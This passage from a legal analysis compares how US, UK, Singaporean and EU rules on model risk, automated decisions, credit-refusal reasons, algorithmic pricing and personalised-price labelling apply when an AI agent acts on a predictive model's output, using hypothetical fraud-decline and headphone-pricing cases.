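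The company's duties are harder to identify, because some rules cover the predictive model, some cover the agent and some cover the decision they produce together. In one hypothetical case, a fraud model scores a $500 payment, and an agent investigates and declines it. In another, a demand model recommends $90 for a pair of headphones, but an agent charges one customer $99 because she wrote in the chat that she needs them by tomorrow.

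### American guidance on bank models

For 15 years, the main American guidance on models in banking was SR 11-7, issued in April 2011 by the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks. It defined a model broadly, as a quantitative method that turns input data into estimates. The regulators expected each bank to list and document its models, have independent experts challenge them, and review each one at least once a year. Validation meant checking a model's design, monitoring it in use and comparing its outputs with real outcomes.

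The regulators replaced SR 11-7 on 17 April 2026. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), known as SR 26-2, keeps the same elements of validation but covers only "complex" quantitative methods, a narrower definition that the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell lists among the key changes. The new guidance is meant mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. Regulators won't criticise a bank merely for departing from it, but they can still act against unsafe practices that result from poor control of model risk. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) also withdrew 1997 guidance on credit-scoring models.

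A footnote in SR 26-2 excludes generative and agentic AI from the guidance because they are "novel and rapidly evolving", but other AI models remain in scope. For the declined payment, the guidance therefore covers the fraud classifier but not the agent that reads its score.

The guidance still gives the bank a reason to examine the classifier and the agent together. It treats the misuse of an accurate model as a source of model risk, and it recommends further analysis when a bank extends a model to a new use. Giving an agent a classifier that the bank validated for use with a fixed threshold is arguably a new use.

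Regulators and commentators disagree about the exclusion. Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, expects banks' other risk-management practices to support the adoption of agents, according to Law360's *OCC Says AI Presents A Double-Edged Sword To Banks*. Stanley (2026) argues in *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction* that banks still have to deal with the risks. American Banker complains in *Regulators guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* that bankers must sort out many of the problems themselves. FINOS, a foundation for open-source software in finance, notes that other laws still apply to a generative lending system, but that a bank no longer has a single framework for defending it.

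State officials have been more active. State attorneys general want Congress to move in the opposite direction from the federal agencies (Pape, 2026, *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system*). State agencies supervise about 79% of American banks, and in September 2026 their umbrella group published questions and risk tiers that examiners may use (Pape, 2026, *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*).

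The OCC (2026) partly filled the gap on 4 November with a framework for its own examiners. The framework covers agents in lending, payments and fraud detection, and uses the term "super intelligence" for the technology, following an executive order. Examiners may judge risk by the consequences of a failure and the agent's freedom to act, rather than by how advanced the technology is. A simple agent that can start transactions could therefore count as riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps staff draft documents.

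The OCC's framework comes closer than SR 26-2 to covering an agent together with the predictive model it runs, because it suggests assessing each use as a whole, including the agent's permissions and its dependence on other systems. But it creates no new requirements for banks, as Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) explains.

### British and Singaporean guidance

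The British equivalent is SS1/23, a statement by the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which supervises banks. Its 2023 text counts a method as a model even if its output is qualitative, so it could well cover an agent's verdict of "probably fraud". But according to the PRA's *PS6/23* (2023), the statement applies only to firms that have permission to use internal models for regulatory purposes. Lagan reports in *Stress-testing models face greater scrutiny under SS1/23* that an April 2026 amendment extended it to those banks' stress-testing models.

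British firms seem content with this approach. At roundtables summarised by the Bank of England (2026), several called SS1/23 pragmatic, and most saw no need yet for detailed rules on AI.

The 7 October 2026 guidelines from Singapore's central bank apply to all financial institutions and all AI technologies, according to Xinhua's *Singapore issues AI risk-management guidelines for financial institutions* (2026). Digital Policy Alert's *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management* records that they explicitly include agents. A bank is also accountable for AI that another company supplies or runs for it, according to CNA's *Financial institutions remain accountable for third-party AI under new MAS guidelines* (2026).

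Baker McKenzie's *Singapore MAS publishes consultation paper on proposed guidelines on AI risk management* reports that the 2025 draft of the guidelines defined an AI model, an AI system and a use case separately, but allowed "AI" to mean any of them. The industry association ASIFMA (2026) objected that the draft used the terms interchangeably. The objection matters when an agent runs a fraud model, because the bank needs to know whether to assess the agent and the model separately, together or both. Tan (2026) reports in *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore’s financial sector* that the central bank plans to consult in 2027 on further guidance for agents.

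| Text | Fraud model | Agent | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US, SR 26-2 | In scope | Out of scope | Current, but not enforceable |
| US, OCC framework | Mainly left to SR 26-2 | In scope | Current, for examiners |
| UK, SS1/23 | In scope | Probably in scope | Current, for banks with approved internal models |
| Singapore guidelines | In scope | In scope | Take effect in October 2027 and October 2028 |

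### High-risk uses in the EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act regulates AI systems mainly according to how they are used. It defines a system as software that infers from its inputs how to produce outputs such as predictions or decisions, so a fraud model and the agent that calls it could count as one system. The supplier of the underlying language model has separate duties.

The high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act include judging people's creditworthiness or giving them a credit score, and assessing risks and setting prices for individuals in life and health insurance. The entry on credit excludes systems for detecting financial fraud. Declining the payment is therefore not a high-risk use, and neither is setting the headphone price, because ordinary retail pricing isn't on the list.

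The exception depends on the purpose, so the bank could lose it by also using the agent's findings to judge whether the customer could repay a loan. A health insurer that lets an agent adjust a premium set by a model would be running a high-risk system.

The Act exempts some systems in the listed areas if they do only minor tasks, such as preparing material for a person to assess. But this exemption never applies to a system that profiles people, and estimating someone's credit risk is profiling. A bank therefore can't avoid the rules by describing its credit agent as an assistant. A bank that adapts a general-purpose agent for credit scoring can also take on a provider's duties, which include risk management, record-keeping and designing the system for human oversight.

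None of these high-risk duties applies yet. The duties for Annex III uses were due to apply in August 2026, but an amendment called the Digital Omnibus, in force since 27 July, postponed them to 2 December 2027. The duties for high-risk AI in regulated products, such as lifts and toys, will apply from 2 August 2028. The National Law Review reported the new dates in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The European Commission had argued that companies needed technical standards that weren't ready, while digital-rights groups opposed the amendment because it weakened protections.

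### The SCHUFA judgment and an agent that follows the score

Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data-protection law, already gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. A company can make such a decision if it is necessary for a contract, if a law authorises it or if the person has explicitly consented. When it relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the person ask for human intervention, give their view and contest the decision.

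In 2023 the Court of Justice of the European Union had to decide whether a credit score could count as a decision. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had given a loan applicant a poor score, and the lender refused the loan. When the applicant asked how it had calculated the score, SCHUFA outlined its method but kept the weights secret, and argued that lenders made the decisions.

The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on 7 December 2023 that producing a credit score is an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, a poor score led to a refusal in almost all cases. The Court also saw a gap in legal protection if only the lender's action counted as a decision, because the applicant couldn't get an explanation from SCHUFA, the credit agency, and the lender wouldn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

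For a bank that runs both the fraud model and the agent, it makes little difference how often the agent overrides the score. The whole process is automated if no person takes part, and better judgement by the agent can't replace human involvement.

The agent's behaviour matters more when another company supplies the score. If the agent almost always repeats the score, as Wang and Vemuri's does, the score itself would probably count as a decision, and the supplier would then have duties to the customer too.

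The Court set no percentage, and the agent's overall rate of agreement with the score may be the wrong measure. Suppose 1,000 people apply for loans and 100 get poor scores. The agent approves the other 900 but refuses only 60 of the 100. Its decisions agree with the score in 96% of cases, but a poor score leads to refusal only 60% of the time, which is far from "almost all cases". A supplier that wants to know its legal position should therefore look at how often the agent refuses people with poor scores.

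The same reasoning could apply to banks that rely on a person to approve the agent's decisions. Under guidelines from European data-protection authorities, human involvement counts only if the person has the authority and competence to change the decision. A reviewer who approves every recommendation within seconds probably wouldn't meet that standard.

A single declined purchase may not be significant enough for Article 22 to apply, although a frozen account probably would be. Whether or not Article 22 applies, the EU's second Payment Services Directive requires a bank that blocks a card to tell the customer and give its reasons, unless this would compromise security or break another law. This duty applies whichever component caused the block.

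When Article 22 applies, the company has to give the person an explanation they can use. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment. The Court of Justice ruled that she was entitled to an explanation of how her data had affected the result, and that a complex formula would not be enough. One acceptable method is to show how different data would have changed the outcome. If an agent made the decision, the company would have to show this for the whole process, including the agent's step, because a change in the data that improves the predictive model's score may not change the agent's decision.

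British law is now more permissive. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 allows most significant automated decisions if the company provides safeguards. A decision counts as automated under the Act if no person was meaningfully involved.

### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

American lenders have to explain why they refuse credit, whether or not they used software to decide. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, require a lender to give the applicant the specific principal reasons or offer to provide them on request. Saying that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score is not enough.

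The official commentary on Regulation B covers lenders that combine a score with human judgement, and its approach fits an agent well. The reasons a lender gives for refusing a loan must come from the stage at which the application failed. Suppose an applicant passes the credit model, but an agent then reads her bank statements and refuses the loan because her income is irregular. The lender must give irregular income as the reason. If she had failed the credit model, the reasons would have to come from the factors in the score.

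A lender therefore needs a record of which component caused the refusal, and can't rely on a language model to reconstruct the reasons afterwards.

These duties still apply after the April 2026 change to the bank guidance, as FINOS notes. The change also left in place the duties in the Fair Credit Reporting Act. Under that Act, a lender that refuses credit because of a credit report must identify the agency that supplied it and tell the applicant how to dispute errors. In 2022 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a federal regulator, warned lenders that using a complex algorithm did not excuse them from giving reasons for a refusal. The bureau has since withdrawn many of its guidance documents, but the duty to give reasons comes from the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, so it doesn't depend on that warning.

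The customer with the declined $500 payment gets much less protection from this law, because Regulation B generally doesn't treat a refusal to authorise a purchase as an adverse action, even on a credit card. But if the bank closed her credit-card account on suspicion of fraud, it would normally have to explain why.

### Parallel prices without an agreement

Competition law mostly prohibits agreements between competitors, and high prices alone don't prove one. Section 1 of the US Sherman Act requires a contract, combination or conspiracy. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), the Supreme Court confirmed that companies don't break this law merely by following each other's behaviour, even knowingly. The equivalent EU rule requires an agreement or a "concerted practice". In *Wood Pulp* (1993), the Court of Justice held that parallel prices prove such a practice only if there is no other plausible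 explanation.

Two retailers whose agents separately learn to avoid price cuts, as some did in the pricing simulations, would therefore probably not break either law. Their customers could still pay as much as under a cartel. To stop this, a regulator would need a different law or evidence that the retailers had coordinated, for example by agreeing to use the same pricing instructions.

The legal risk is greater when competitors share software. In 2024 the US Department of Justice sued RealPage for using competing landlords' confidential data in software that recommends rents to them. RealPage replied that landlords were free to reject its recommendations. In a proposed settlement in November 2025, it agreed to stop using competitors' confidential data when recommending rents, though it could still train its models on such data if the data were at least 12 months old.

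Las Vegas hotels won a similar dispute in *Gibson v. Cendyn* (2025). Guests claimed that shared pricing software had raised room rates, but a federal appeals court upheld the dismissal of their claim. On appeal, the guests no longer argued that the hotels had agreed with each other. The court held that each hotel's separate licence for the software didn't restrain competition between the hotels.

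AB 325, which changed California's competition law on 1 January 2026, prohibits using a "common pricing algorithm" as part of a conspiracy, or coercing another company to adopt the price the algorithm recommends. The definition covers any method that two or more parties use and that relies on competitors' data, confidential or not, to influence a price. It therefore covers an agent, a predictive model or both together. The statute also makes it harder for defendants to get a lawsuit dismissed early. Business groups argued that the bill would discourage the use of ordinary pricing software, which can also lower prices.

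If both headphone retailers license the same agent and it reads each one's public prices, they may well be using a common pricing algorithm, but they don't break AB 325 without a conspiracy or coercion. New York's rule for rents, in force since December 2025, is stricter. A landlord can break it by knowingly or recklessly following recommendations from software that coordinates rents between landlords, even without a direct agreement with the others.

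### A price based on the customer's data

The $99 headphone price raises a separate issue, because the agent set it using what the customer told it. Since November 2025, New York has enforced a law that requires companies to label prices set this way with the words "This price was set by an algorithm using your personal data". The law allows fines of up to $1,000 per violation but doesn't limit the price itself.

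Whether the label is required depends on how the company set the price, regardless of which component used the personal data. The demand model may have no data about the customer, but the agent used her message to adjust its recommendation. The retailer would also need the label if the agent had used her message to offer a discount, but not if it had ignored the message and posted the same price for everybody.

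The National Retail Federation, a US trade group, sued to block the law before it took effect. It argued that the state was forcing shops to display a misleading warning label, because many of them use customers' data to offer discounts. A federal judge dismissed the case, *National Retail Federation v. James*, in October 2025, finding the label factual and reasonably related to the state's aim of informing consumers.

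The EU's Consumer Rights Directive similarly requires online sellers to tell customers before they buy if they have used automated decision-making to personalise the price. California's AB 325 doesn't require such a notice, because it deals with software that competitors share.

New York's label requirement has no express exception for prices that an employee approves. A retailer that omitted the label could argue that a person had set the price, but the argument would be weak if the employee clicked "approve" on every recommendation. It would be stronger if the employee had looked at the evidence and sometimes chosen a different price.
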